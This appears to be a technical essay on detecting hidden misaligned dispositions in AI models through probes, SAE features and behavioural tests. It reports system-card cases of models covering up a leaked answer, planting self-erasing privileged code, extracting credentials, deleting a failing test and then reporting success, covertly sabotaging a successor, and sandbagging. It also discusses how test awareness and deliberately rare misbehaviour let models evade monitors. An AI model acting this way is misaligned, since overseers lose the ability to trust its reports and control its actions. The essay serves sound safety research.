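Screening for rare dispositions makes this instability much worse. In the example with a million transcripts, the probe leaves 989,906 unflagged, including 5 real cases. A random check of 10,000 of these will find 0.05 real cases on average, so about 19 times out of 20 it will find none. Suppose reviewers have also read every transcript the probe flagged and know that 95 are real cases.

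- If the check finds no real case, the corrected sensitivity is 100%.
- If it finds one, that case stands for about 99 in the whole unflagged group, and the corrected sensitivity is 95 / (95 + 99), or 49%.

The true sensitivity is 95%, but this check can't produce that estimate. If reviewers read 10,000 unflagged transcripts and find no real cases, then by the rule of three there could still be up to 297 missed cases, and the sensitivity could be as low as 24%. To show that the sensitivity is at least 80%, they would have to read about 125,000 unflagged transcripts without finding a real case.

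### Looking for the missed cases

Random audits are still worth doing because they can reveal a much larger failure. If the probe missed 5,000 real cases of a kind nobody had thought of, a random check of 10,000 unflagged transcripts would find about 50 of them. But there are better places to look for a small number of misses.

The most obvious place to look for missed cases is among the flags that the second test dismissed. In the example, about 10,000 dismissed flags contain 9.5 real cases, or roughly 1 in 1,050. Among the transcripts the probe never flagged, the rate is 1 in 198,000. Reading a dismissed flag is therefore about 190 times as likely to turn up a real case as reading an unflagged transcript.

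Reviewers can also read more of the transcripts that scored just below the probe's threshold. If they read one in five of these, each real case they find counts as five in the estimate. This helps find cases the probe narrowly missed but not those it scored very low, so part of the audit should still draw transcripts at random from all scores.

Reviewers should check the unflagged transcripts with the same method they use for the flagged ones. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. This could happen if people read the flagged transcripts and a language model checked the rest. If the language model overlooked subtle cases, the audit would fail to find the ones the signal had missed.

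Because real cases are scarce, the operator can test the system with seeds, which are transcripts with known misconduct added to the normal traffic. The operator counts how many seeds reach the reviewers and how many the reviewers recognise. The seeds have to enter before the first stage, the probe, because seeds added later can't show what it misses. The screened model should also have produced the seeds itself, because its activations may differ when it reads someone else's text. A hundred seeds give a usable estimate of sensitivity, but only for the kinds of misconduct they include.

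The third option is to screen all the traffic a second time with a different method. For coding agents, this could be a program that compares the agent's report with a log of the commands it ran. Suppose reviewers confirm 20 cases among the transcripts this program flags, and the probe had independently flagged 12 of them. The probe's estimated sensitivity is then 12 / 20, or 60%, with a 95% interval of 36–81%. This estimate doesn't require reading hundreds of thousands of unflagged transcripts, and reviewers can study the 8 cases the probe missed.

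The estimate is too high if the same cases are easy for both screens to catch. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* notes that tests based on similar principles tend to be wrong on the same cases. A log and a probe are probably different enough for a rough estimate, but two probes trained on the same labels are not. The log can't catch deception that leaves no trace in an agent's actions.

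### From misuse to hidden dispositions

Much of what these companies learned about misuse should also apply to a screen for a model's own dispositions. The arithmetic is the same, and a probe takes just as little compute to run. Long inputs and hard negatives are likely to cause similar trouble. The operator can also limit the second stage's workload without any labelled cases. Pona and colleagues use a sample of typical traffic to choose a threshold that, with 90% confidence, keeps the share of conversations sent on below a set limit. Their method can also guarantee a minimum accuracy, but that requires correct labels.

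Getting those labels is the main obstacle. A request for help with a weapon counts as misuse because of what it asks for, so anyone can write examples and most readers will agree on them. Anthropic trained its 2025 classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful, and Google had cybersecurity experts write and label attacks. McKenzie and colleagues noticeably improved their probe by adding only 32 labelled conversations from the intended setting, half of them high-stakes. For a hidden disposition, even 16 confirmed cases from real use may be more than anyone has, and staged cases have the problems described in the previous section. McKenzie's team left detecting scheming to future work.

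Misuse filters also have an easier second stage, because a language model that reads the exchange can usually tell what the user is asking for. A model that deceives its users may leave a transcript that looks innocent. Suppose the second stage reads only the text and recognises 20% of the real cases that the probe sends to it. In the example, it would confirm 19 real cases and 10 false alarms. Despite a respectable PPV of 66%, the screen would miss 81 of the 100 real cases, including 76 that the probe had correctly flagged and the second stage had rejected.

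The operator might then conclude that the probe raises too many false alarms and tighten its threshold, which would make it miss more real cases. Rereading the dismissed flags might not reveal the mistake, because a human reader would see the same innocent-looking text. The second stage needs evidence that isn't in the transcript, for example from testing how the model behaves when someone changes the situation.

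## Following up a flag with behavioural tests

An investigator can follow up a flag in five steps. They first read the transcript to see where the signal fired, then look for a harmless explanation. If the flag still looks suspicious, they rerun the situation, changing one circumstance at a time, intervene on the internal signal, and search for the same behaviour in new situations. The quick steps come first so that investigators can rule out most false alarms before starting the slow steps.

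The fullest public examples are in Anthropic's system cards, its long safety reports on each new model. The cards for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describe what SAE features flagged and what the researchers did next.

### Where the flags come from

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic screened transcripts from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. An automated pipeline wrote pairs of texts that differed in one concept, such as deception or distress, and used them to find SAE features for that concept. The screen then ran as follows:

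1. During training, the pipeline periodically sampled transcripts and recorded each feature's highest activation in each transcript.
2. It flagged a transcript if that activation was in the top 1% for a calibration set.
3. A Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters and discarded those where the feature had fired for an uninteresting reason, for example because the model was reading about deception or writing fiction that involved it.
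4. Researchers read the most worrying of the remaining clusters.

The 1% is the share of transcripts each feature flags when the traffic resembles the calibration set. A feature unrelated to deception would flag just as many, so the 1% is not a false-positive rate. Anthropic doesn't report a false-positive rate, how many flags the clustering discarded, or whether those included any real cases. Its published examples show that the screen can find misconduct, but nobody can calculate the screen's PPV or sensitivity from them.

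The company sometimes fixed training problems the screen revealed, but it never rewarded or penalised the model for its feature activations. Doing so could have weakened the screen.

### Reading the flagged transcript

Where a signal appears in a transcript can matter more than how strong it is. During internal use at Anthropic, an early version of Mythos Preview had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While debugging something else, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the results included the answer. No worrying feature was active while it wrote the search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident. Once the answer was visible, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active. The model then submitted the leaked value and widened its confidence interval to make the result look less suspicious.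 Features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active as it did this.

A single score for the whole transcript could not have distinguished the accident from the cover-up. But the cover-up could have been detected without the features, because the model had written out its plan to make the interval look plausible.

Internal evidence adds more when the model's text can be read innocently. In another episode, the model lacked permission to edit some files, so it planted code in a configuration file that would run with higher privileges. It made the code disable itself afterwards and said in a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean. As it ran the cleanup, features for strategic manipulation fired. The researchers also used an activation verbaliser, a version of the model trained to describe activations in words, which produced the phrase "cleanup to avoid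 detection". They warn that a verbaliser's descriptions can include false details, and they trust a concept more if it recurs across many tokens.

The researchers chose both episodes because the model had covered something up, so the episodes can't show how often the same features fire when the model is hiding nothing. Coding agents often delete temporary files for good reasons. To judge how much weight a concealment feature deserves, an investigator should check how often it fires during a few hundred of these legitimate cleanups.

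### Looking for a harmless explanation

The first step after a flag is to check the prompt. Anthropic tracked a feature in Opus 4.5 that responded to fraud and deception, typically in texts about scams. It also fired when users asked the model to play a human character, even for a harmless exercise in which a call-centre trainee practised with a simulated customer. In another conversation, the feature fired on a request to write empathetic, professional emails, before the instructions asked the model to mislead people into thinking they were dealing with a human.

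The researchers concluded that the model had learned some connection between role play and deception. The model may only have been checking whether the role play was deceptive so that it could refuse if necessary, but they could not rule out that it classified the role play as deceptive. Either way, the call-centre flag is a false alarm for a screen meant to catch a model that deceives its users.

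Another feature in Opus 4.5 has the alarming label of goal-directed AI behaviour and instrumental convergence (the tendency of very different goals to require the same means, such as power). In some training tasks, Anthropic had added a prompt that encouraged the model to maximise its score on the grading criteria, and the feature fired very often on this prompt. The obvious explanation is that the feature responded to the prompt's wording.

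A fault in the environment can also explain a flag. Anthropic describes a training task that required Mythos Preview to delete files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool. The model emptied the files instead, and a feature for guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing fired. The solution was valid, but the researchers were still concerned that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions even when it internally represents doing so as wrong. There may therefore be a reason to change the training even when a flagged action has an innocent explanation.

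Sometimes the internal tools support different explanations. A safety classifier once stopped Mythos Preview from putting a dangerous permissions flag into a script. The model agreed with the decision, then left a place in the script where the user could add the flag and explained this in a comment. Features for secrecy and policy violation fired, but the verbaliser's descriptions presented the workaround as legitimate. The researchers interpreted the features as tracking the act of getting round a check, not a belief that this was wrong. An investigator should record that the model circumvented the check but that its intention is unclear.

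Investigators can easily think of a harmless explanation for almost any flag, so they have to test the explanation with a prediction that could fail. If role play caused the flag, the feature should activate just as strongly on role play that misleads nobody, and it should not activate when the user makes the same request without the role play.

### Changing one circumstance at a time

Rerunning the situation tests such predictions and also measures how often the behaviour recurs. Anthropic took internal coding transcripts in which the model had done something destructive, cut them off just before that action, and had the model continue them repeatedly. The model was generally less likely to act destructively if it deliberated first, which gave the researchers something specific to investigate.

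Suppose a model deletes a colleague's work in 30 of 100 reruns, but in only 10 of 100 after the investigator removes a sentence about an urgent deadline. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 9 to 31, so the deadline very probably matters. With only 20 reruns of each version, the same rates would mean 6 deletions and 2, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

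The investigator should then restore the deadline before changing anything else, such as the mention of monitoring, the model's assigned role or its access to a tool. If two circumstances change together, the investigator can't tell which one affected the model's behaviour. An informal 2026 study of scheming tests found this problem in a standard scenario where developers plan to turn a defensive security agent into an offensive one. This plan threatens both the agent's own goal and the safety of other people, so resistance to it could be self-preservation or a principled objection. The researchers separated the two by writing four versions of the scenario, with both threats, only the first, only the second, or neither.

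Comparing the model with an earlier version of itself can show whether later training made a behaviour more common. Anthropic gave the truncated transcripts to the base model, which had not yet had its later training. The base model cheated on tasks and overstepped its instructions less often than the finished model, but it engaged in deception and destructive actions modestly more often. The comparison is imperfect because a transcript may contain subtle misconduct before the cut, which the base model then continues.

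### Intervening on the signal

Changing a feature's activation can help validate a probe, and it can also test an explanation of a particular episode. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked Mythos Preview to fix a bug and submit the signed result, but the model lacked the credentials it needed. It eventually tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active during the attempt.

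Weakening and strengthening that feature both reduced the search for credentials, although strengthening it should have increased the search if the feature drove it. After weakening, the model continued by ordinary means without considering a search of memory, and after strengthening, it stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate strengthening made misconduct more common and greater strengthening made it rarer. The researchers suspect that such features represent both the forbidden action and the fact that it is bad.

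An investigator who tried only one strength in one direction could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about what the feature does. They need to try several strengths in both directions, and to read the transcripts, because a refusal and an ordinary solution both count as "no misconduct".

These tests also need random directions for comparison. When Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.5's representations of being tested, misaligned behaviour in its automated audits rose modestly. Suppressing random directions had a similar but weaker effect, so part of the rise came from disturbing the model. In a separate test for blackmail, suppressing some of the chosen directions raised the rate slightly, while suppressing random ones did not, which is better evidence that awareness of being tested mattered.

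Some follow-ups don't test whether the flagged reasoning affects behaviour. Anthropic reports a training episode in which Mythos Preview had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying it. It then reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbaliser's descriptions mentioned a grader on about 10% of the tokens, although the model never mentioned grading. No SAE feature for grader awareness was active, which the researchers attribute to the limits of their SAE. They didn't test whether this hidden reasoning affected what the model did. The record of its actions shows that it deleted the file and concealed this, but its motive is still a hypothesis.

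### Searching for the same behaviour elsewhere

A single confirmed episode doesn't show whether a model behaves that way regularly. Anthropic pursued this question after an automated auditor gave an early version of Opus 4.5 fake search results with reports that the company had disbanded its interpretability team amid a crisis. The model told the user that interpretability research was making interesting progress and never mentioned the reports.

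On the fake results, a feature was active for prompt injection, which is text planted in a document or search result to hijack a model. A feature for ignoring such text fired before the answer, and a feature for "holding back one's true thoughts" was also active. The researchers inferred that the model had correctly identified the results as planted and ignored them, probably because of its training, but had internally represented its silence as concealment.

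They then monitored these features on a random sample of training transcripts and found the same pattern in several. In one, the model ignored a planted instruction to write in capital letters and didn't mention it. This suggested that the strange answer to one user was part of a habit that probably came from training. The flag had caught a real behaviour, but there was no sign of a hidden goal. Anthropic considers silence about an injection acceptable in many cases but doesn't want the model to think of it as hiding something from the user.

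The search could only find cases in which the same features fired. A second search could start from transcripts that contain planted text and check if the model mentions it, even when the features did not fire. This would find silent omissions that the features missed. It would also show how often the features fire when the model openly reports the injection, which is a false-positive rate for treating them as a sign of silent omission.

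The researchers also had Opus 4.5 comment on the transcript from outside its usual role, by generating either an analysis of the conversation or the user's next message. Of 30 analyses, 12 mentioned that the answer could count as uncooperative or deceptive. In a second case of omission, the generated user was noticeably concerned in 5 of 10 samples. The user was concerned in all 10 when the researchers supplied the opening words "Why are you", but this is weaker evidence than the first result because those words invite a complaint.

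Persistent questioning can reveal more than a single question. Anthropic gave models a secret password and told them never to reveal it, then had an automated investigator try to extract it. No model was particularly robust in long conversations. Mythos Preview still kept the secret after 100 turns in about 15% of investigations, according to hugobowne's summary of the card (*Section 4b*). However, the password was in the model's prompt, and a disposition learned in training may be harder to extract.

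### What the later cards added

These methods quickly became routine. For Opus 4.7, released nine days after the Mythos Preview card appeared, Anthropic reused the screening procedure and referred to the earlier card for the method. Suppressing Opus 4.7's representation of being tested reportedly increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in any previous generation. A critique of the Opus 4.8 card argued that monitoring written reasoning misses whatever the model doesn't write down, and that the card underestimates evaluation awareness. It also argued that most of the evaluators are models from the same family as Opus 4.8 and may share its assumptions.

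In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties. In September, in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It cited incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, which are behavioural evidence. Anthropic kept the estimate at "low" for Opus 5.5 later that month. In the review *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi tentatively accepts "low" for the next models too, but complains that such judgements rest on "vibes".

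The Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview cards give false-positive rates for monitors that read an agent's text in staged sabotage tasks, but not for feature flags. Anthropic set the monitor for Opus 4.5 to flag about 1% of harmless runs, and the monitor for Mythos Preview flagged about 2%. Measuring the same rate for feature flags would require only a set of harmless transcripts and would make the feature results much easier to interpret.

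### Errors in the behavioural test

A behavioural test used to confirm a flag is a second detector, which can also be wrong. The informal study of scheming tests described above found serious false positives and false negatives.

The project's researchers gave agents up to 20 turns on a simulated computer and told them either that they were being evaluated or that they were in real use. They measured scheming as the difference in misconduct between the two conditions. OpenAI's o1 scored +0.40, the strongest result in the project, but the researchers then read the transcripts and found a scoring error. The task began with an empty output file, and the scoring program checked that file after the model's first turn, when the model had only read it. The program found the required entries missing and recorded a covert violation. One violation was enough to fail the whole run, so nothing the model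 did later could correct the error.

Of the 712 affected runs, 676 (95%) were false positives. After the correction, o1's score was zero. More runs would have made the false result look more certain, because the bug affected nearly every run in which the agent read the file before writing to it.

The security agent scenario produced the opposite error. In one version, the agent keeps its own goal but learns that a harmful successor will run alongside it. The detector checked for covert action and recorded a response from Claude Opus 4.6 in only 12% of 60 runs. A classifier that read the transcripts found that the model had responded in every run, secretly sabotaging the successor in 12% and objecting openly in the other 88%, for instance by recommending against deployment in its report.

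The 12% was correct as a measure of covert sabotage, but treating it as a measure of whether the model reacted at all made the model look indifferent when it usually protested openly. The researchers nearly dropped another model, Minimax-M3, from the study for the same reason.

The better classifier was tested on only 35 held-out transcripts, all labelled by one person. It matched every label, but with so few transcripts its true accuracy could be as low as 90%. Most behavioural detectors receive even less checking. The researchers believe that reading ten transcripts at the start would have revealed both errors.

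Graders that look for sandbagging also produce many false alarms. Anthropic had a model grade 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests on versions of Opus 4.5. A researcher checked every flag for sandbagging or other concerning behaviour, except those from one test with many outright refusals, and attributed all the checked flags to grader error. In a similar review of Mythos Preview, according to hugobowne, 20 of 1,000 transcripts went to manual review and one showed possible sandbagging. That is a PPV of 5% (95% interval 0.1% to 25%), although several of the other 19 showed different misconduct, such as cheating.

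### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness can lower a behavioural test's sensitivity. Let r be the share of tests that a model with the disposition recognises, s_u the chance that it misbehaves in a test it doesn't recognise, and s_a the chance that it misbehaves in one it does. Then

sensitivity = (1 − r) × s_u + r × s_a

If half of bad models recognise the test, and it catches none of them but 60% of the rest, its sensitivity is 0.5 × 0% + 0.5 × 60% = 30%.

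These quantities are hard to measure, but Anthropic has tried to estimate how often Mythos Preview recognises a test without saying so. Its researchers first removed scenarios that mentioned evaluation. They then applied the verbaliser to the token just before each of the model's answers and had another model look for signs of awareness in the resulting descriptions. They found such signs in about 29% of separate conversations, the figure mentioned earlier. The model was aware of the test in 7.6% of single turns, whether or not it said so, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. Most complete investigations contained some hidden awareness, partly because some ended with an open discussion of the test.

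As a control, the researchers applied the same method to about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions and found signs of hidden awareness in seven, or about 0.3%. If the model never took those sessions for tests, this is the method's false-positive rate on ordinary coding work. It is the closest thing to a false-positive rate for an internal signal in the Mythos Preview analysis. The researchers caution that the rate could be higher in real situations with higher stakes, which most resemble tests.

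The same data give a rough idea of sensitivity. hugobowne lists the parts of the 7.6%: awareness that only the verbaliser detected (6.5%), awareness that the model only stated (0.8%), and both (0.3%). The model therefore stated its awareness in 1.1% of turns, and the verbaliser detected it in 0.3 / 1.1, or about 27%, of those. If it were equally sensitive to unstated awareness, the true share of aware turns would be

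(6.8% − 0.3%) / (27% − 0.3%) ≈ 24%

This calculation is fragile because it rests on very few turns with stated awareness, and because the model may have recognised some tests only while writing its answer, after the token the verbaliser examined. But it is still reason not to treat the 7.6% as an upper limit.

A model's stated awareness of being tested is an even worse guide on its own. In findings that Anthropic published, the UK's AI Security Institute compared an early version of Opus 4.5 with Sonnet 4.5 in coding scenarios. Without written reasoning, Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested in 12.7% of cases, compared with 26.5% for Sonnet 4.5. But when asked directly, Opus 4.5 was 2–3% more accurate at telling tests from real use.

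Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic suppressed representations related to testing and monitoring in an early version of Mythos Preview. Cooperation with misuse increased the most, while deception changed little and never scored above 4 out of 10 in any transcript. The experiment therefore reduced confidence in a clean result on misuse more than in a clean result on deception. The scenarios that most often produced hidden awareness of being tested included threats of shutdown and highly autonomous agents in high-stakes situations, but the model's scores in those scenarios were not obviously different from its scores elsewhere.

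In the informal study, models also behaved about the same whether they believed they were in an evaluation or in real use. They mentioned a possible evaluation in 60–87% of runs when a memo said that their actions would be logged and reviewed, and in 0–40% with a more mundane note, though each model had only ten runs with that note. This is reassuring about those models, but it can't establish the test's sensitivity, because a model without the disposition behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test. Measuring how many dangerous models a test would miss requires models known to have the disposition.

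### How much a clean result is worth

Suppose a developer screens whole models and starts with a 2% probability that a given model has a dangerous disposition. The detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and it flags the model. In odds form:

- The prior odds are 2 to 98, or 0.0204.
- The flag multiplies them by 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, giving 0.367, a probability of 27%.

The developer then runs a behavioural test with a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 99%, and the model passes.

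- The clean result multiplies the odds by 0.70 / 0.99 = 0.707, giving 0.260, a probability of 21%.

Passing the behavioural test is only weak reassurance, because most models with the disposition would also pass. Among 1,000 models, 20 would have the disposition, and the detector would flag 18 of them along with 49 harmless ones. The behavioural test would catch about 5 of the 18 and miss the other 13. About 61 flagged models would pass in total, so the share of them with the disposition would again be 21%.

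A failed test would be far more informative, because harmless models rarely fail it. The next table shows how the result depends on the test's sensitivity, with specificity fixed at 99%.

| Sensitivity of the behavioural test | Probability after a clean result | Probability after a failed test |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21% | 92% |
| 60% | 13% | 96% |
| 90% | 3.6% | 97% |

The test would need a sensitivity of 94.5% for one clean result to bring the probability back to 2%. Several weaker tests could do the same if their misses were independent. Each clean result from the 30% test multiplies the odds by 0.707, so nine of them would bring the probability down to 1.6%.

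It is hard to justify treating test results as independent when evaluation awareness causes the misses. Suppose half of all bad models recognise every test and always pass, while the other half recognise none and fail each test 60% of the time. A single test still has a sensitivity of 30%. But after nine clean results, the probability that the model is bad is about 17%, because the tests have ruled out almost all the bad models that can't recognise them and none of those that can. More tests of this kind would not help. The developer would need evidence that the model couldn't recognise as a test, such as records of its real work.

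A model could also pass by misbehaving too rarely for a short test to catch it. Anthropic checked whether models can do this deliberately by asking them to take a harmless action in 1% of 4,000 trials. Without help, Mythos Preview never took the action. It did so twice when the prompt included a random identifier, and 18 times when the prompt included a suggested way to generate randomness. A clean result from this model is therefore unlikely to be due to deliberately rare misbehaviour. But a model that misbehaves only in response to a trigger, as the sleeper agents did, would not need randomness to pass.

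### When to close a flag

Closing a flag means deciding that it needs no further investigation. An investigator can reasonably do so in any of these cases:

- The flagged event didn't happen. For example, the log shows that a scoring program misread an empty file.
- A harmless explanation has correctly predicted the results of new tests. The signal disappears when the investigator removes its supposed cause, and the model still behaves well with the same opportunity to misbehave.
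- The probability has fallen below a level that the developer fixed before the tests. The calculation must use a sensitivity measured on models with a comparable disposition, and the lower end of its interval.

The flag should stay open if the only evidence against it is a clean result from a test of low or unknown sensitivity. It should also stay open if:

- the investigator could not recreate the circumstances in which the signal fired
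- the model may have recognised the follow-up as a test, and misconduct becomes more common when the investigator suppresses that recognition but not when they suppress random directions
- the signal still fires after the investigator has removed the supposed harmless cause
- the explanation rests only on what the model says about its own motives.

An innocent explanation for one flagged transcript doesn't clear the model. If role play explains a flag, the investigator can close that flag and similar ones, but role play doesn't explain a flag raised when an agent hid a failed test.

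The developer can keep working with the model while a flag is open, but withhold access to sensitive systems, keep complete logs and require approval for actions that are hard to reverse. If these restrictions cost C and would prevent a harm of size H whenever the model has the disposition, they are worth imposing when the probability that it has the disposition is greater than C / H. At 21%, the harm has to be only about five times the cost, compared with fifty times at the original 2%.

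When closing a flag, the investigator should record the reason and the conditions under which it holds. If the model later receives new training, a new tool or a longer memory, the harmless explanation may no longer apply, and someone should repeat the tests that supported it.

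## Deciding whether an internal signal can replace behavioural evaluation

Most of the follow-ups above use a behavioural test to make the final judgement. Some researchers would instead judge a model by its internals alone. Others would use internal signals only to decide where to look, or to explain misconduct that has already happened.

### Four positions

The argument for replacing behavioural evaluation is that a hostile and very capable model would behave just like an honest one when tested, so only its internals could reveal the difference. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda report in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that people frequently argue this way, and cite Bereska and Gavves (2024) and Sharkey and colleagues (2025) for the relevant interpretability methods.

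Cooney and colleagues describe a similar ambition, which they call the strong hope. A detector would support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with a probability of at least 95%", which a safety argument could then use. They think this might work because a model that pursues a plan across many separate conversations without getting caught probably has to be aware of its goal in all of them. They also say it might fail, because training could produce a model with a bad goal that it doesn't know about, and a lie detector would not flag that model's denial.

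Those who prefer triage point out that false alarms outnumber real cases when the disposition is rare. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* gives a second reason. Developers can use a probe without understanding the model, but the essay argues that validating the probe requires either a better understanding of the model's internals or extensive behavioural evidence. Without that understanding, a developer would still need behavioural evaluation to find out whether the probe works.

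A third approach starts with behaviour and uses internals to explain it. Cooney and colleagues point out that a single dangerous action is hard to distinguish from a mistake that is unlikely to happen again. Evidence that the model had a harmful goal would suggest that it will try again. However, investigators have to wait for the model to misbehave, and then they need access to it, which outsiders may not get. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. Goyal and colleagues note that the investigators had six days and seven agreed questions, and could not query the main model involved.

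Finally, a developer can let either kind of evidence raise concern on its own. This fits what Cooney and colleagues call the weak hope, in which a lie detector is one auditing tool among many. A moderately accurate detector is then good enough, even if it responds to misbehaviour in general and not to lying. Nanda similarly views internal signals as one imperfect safeguard among several. Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend probes for every deployment of a potentially risky model, but warn that false positives may be a problem in realistic use.

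### The same numbers under each policy

These positions lead to different decisions about the same models. As in the example of the flagged model, 2% of models have the disposition, the detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and the behavioural test has a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 99%. We assume that the two tests make errors independently. The last two columns show the results if the behavioural test has a sensitivity of 80% instead of 30%.

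| A model counts as dangerous if | Sensitivity (test catches 30%) | PPV (test catches 30%) | Sensitivity (test catches 80%) | PPV (test catches 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the internal signal flags it | 90% | 27% | 90% | 27% |
| it fails the behavioural test | 30% | 38% | 80% | 62% |
| both happen | 27% | 92% | 72% | 97% |
| either happens | 93% | 24% | 98% | 25% |

Among 1,000 models, the internal signal flags 18 bad ones and 49 harmless ones, as before. If the developer also requires confirmation from a behavioural test with 30% sensitivity, that test clears nearly all the false alarms, but it also clears an average of 12.6 of the 18 bad models. The resulting PPV of 92% is high, but it doesn't account for the bad models that passed the behavioural test. If the behavioural test catches 80% of bad models, it misses only 3.6 of the 18 on average, which may be acceptable in exchange for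 removing 48 or 49 false alarms.

The order of the tests does not change these results, because the same models fail both, but it does change how many models need a second test. Starting with the detector sends 67 models on to behavioural testing, while starting with the behavioural test sends about 16 on to an internal examination. Testing behaviour first is therefore attractive when the internal examination is a long audit rather than a quick probe. But if the behavioural test misses most bad models, those models will not be audited.

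The best policy depends on how much worse it is to miss a bad model than to act against a harmless one. Suppose a miss is r times as bad. Compared with acting only when both tests are positive, acting on the internal signal alone catches 12.6 more bad models but acts against 48.5 more harmless ones, so it is better when r is above 48.5 / 12.6, or about 4. Acting when either test is positive catches only 0.6 more bad models than the signal alone and acts against 9.3 more harmless ones, so it is better still when r is above about 16. If models mostly hide their dispositions in behavioural tests and r is between 4 and 16, replacing behavioural evaluation with the internal signal is the best of the four policies.

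With the better behavioural test, replacement is not the best policy at any value of r. The developer should require both results before acting when r is below about 6, use the behavioural test alone when r is between about 6 and 13, and act on either result when r is higher. The detector's accuracy has not changed, so the case for replacement depends as much on how badly behavioural tests fail as on how well detectors work.

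These comparisons leave out the cost of testing and assume that the two tests' errors are independent. If every harmless model that failed the behavioural test also set off the detector, the PPV of requiring both tests to flag a model would fall from 92% to 36%. The comparisons also assume that a developer takes the same action whenever a model is classed as dangerous. A developer could instead restrict a model's access to sensitive systems if either test flags it, and scrap the model only if both do.

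### What internals add to reading the transcript

Replacement only makes sense if the activations reveal something that a careful reader of the text would miss. In *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025) measured this by comparing a monitor that saw a probe's reading at each token with one that didn't. They called the improvement the black-to-white boost. It is a more useful measure than the probe's own AUROC, because a probe can score well by catching lies that are obvious from the text. They found that existing deception probes gave "weak but encouraging" boosts.

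There is a theoretical reason to expect probes to add little to a text monitor. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) points out that a fixed model computes its activations from its input, so the activations add no information for someone with the complete input and unlimited ability to analyse it. Real monitors have limited ability, and a probe can use little compute to extract what they would miss. Gao therefore thinks probes may be useful as a first stage even when they add nothing to the predictions of a good text monitor.

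But the proof takes the model as fixed, and the hardest cases involve different models. A model with a hidden goal and a model without one can give the same denial in answer to the same question. Their weights differ, and weights affect the activations, but a reader of the transcript sees neither. This is the strongest argument for measuring internal signals, and the best evidence for it is the hidden-goal experiment by Hollinsworth and colleagues, in which a probe caught 94% of false denials.

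Even there, asking the model a follow-up question worked about as well as using a probe. After each denial, the researchers asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "no" and "yes". Across eight model organisms, this method had a median AUROC of 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for their most flexible probe. The probabilities come from the model's output layer, so an auditor who can obtain them may learn about as much without training a probe or having access to the activations.

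On agent tasks, where actions leave more evidence in the text, the probes' advantage depends on the metric. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested them on two collections of tasks in which some agents secretly pursued a second task. The best probes had AUROCs of 98.7% and 98.0%, compared with 97.7% and 97.6% for the best text monitors. The difference was much larger at a 1% false-positive rate. For agents built on the largest Qwen model, a probe's detection rate on steps after the secret task began was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than that of a monitor based on Kimi K3, another large open model.

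However, the text monitors could not read the agents' written reasoning. The researchers left it out because they expect future models to reveal less there, but many current models still reveal a lot. Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on models trained to lie, and the best was a language model that read the reasoning as well as the answers. Its balanced accuracy was 0.82, compared with medians of 0.50 to 0.65 for the other three. The test favoured this detector, because Cooney and colleagues kept only lies for which the reasoning showed the hidden belief.

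A third test by Hollinsworth and colleagues used false statements that nobody had planted. Models developed in China often repeat the government's position on politically sensitive questions. On all but the smallest model, all four types of probe separated these falsehoods from truthful answers with AUROCs of at least 98%. The researchers present this as a case where text monitors should fail, assuming that the only monitors available share the same censorship. But Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled the answers by reading their text, so an uncensored model can evidently recognise the falsehoods. The probe is therefore useful here because an uncensored monitor is unavailable, not because behavioural evidence is insufficient.

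Goyal and colleagues measured the value of access more systematically by training detectors on instructed lies and giving them increasing access to the model. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Detectors with access to one hidden layer reached an AUROC of 0.92 with 100 transcripts, while those without access to any reached 0.90 with 3,000. The detectors represented the text only by how often each token occurred, so a language model reading the same replies might have gained less from the hidden layer. On the deliberately wrong answers to users with harmful purposes, access to hidden layers slightly lowered the AUROC.

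An activation monitor may also not need the activations from the original conversation. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge whether the narrator of an anecdote was in the wrong, and hinted at the answer the user wanted. They then trained monitors to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. Some monitors used the model's activations from the original conversation. Others used the same model's activations from reading an altered copy, for example one with the same words packed into a single message.

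Monitors given the original computations had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, at most 0.014 higher than the best monitor given altered copies. Most of what they detected was therefore also available when the same model reread the text. The original computations helped more on examples where paraphrasing the question changed what the model would have done without the hint. Replaying the exact prompt and answer worked almost as well as using the live computations, so developers should be able to screen old transcripts without having stored activations. The models in these experiments gave one-word answers with no written reasoning, so the results may not hold for long agent tasks.

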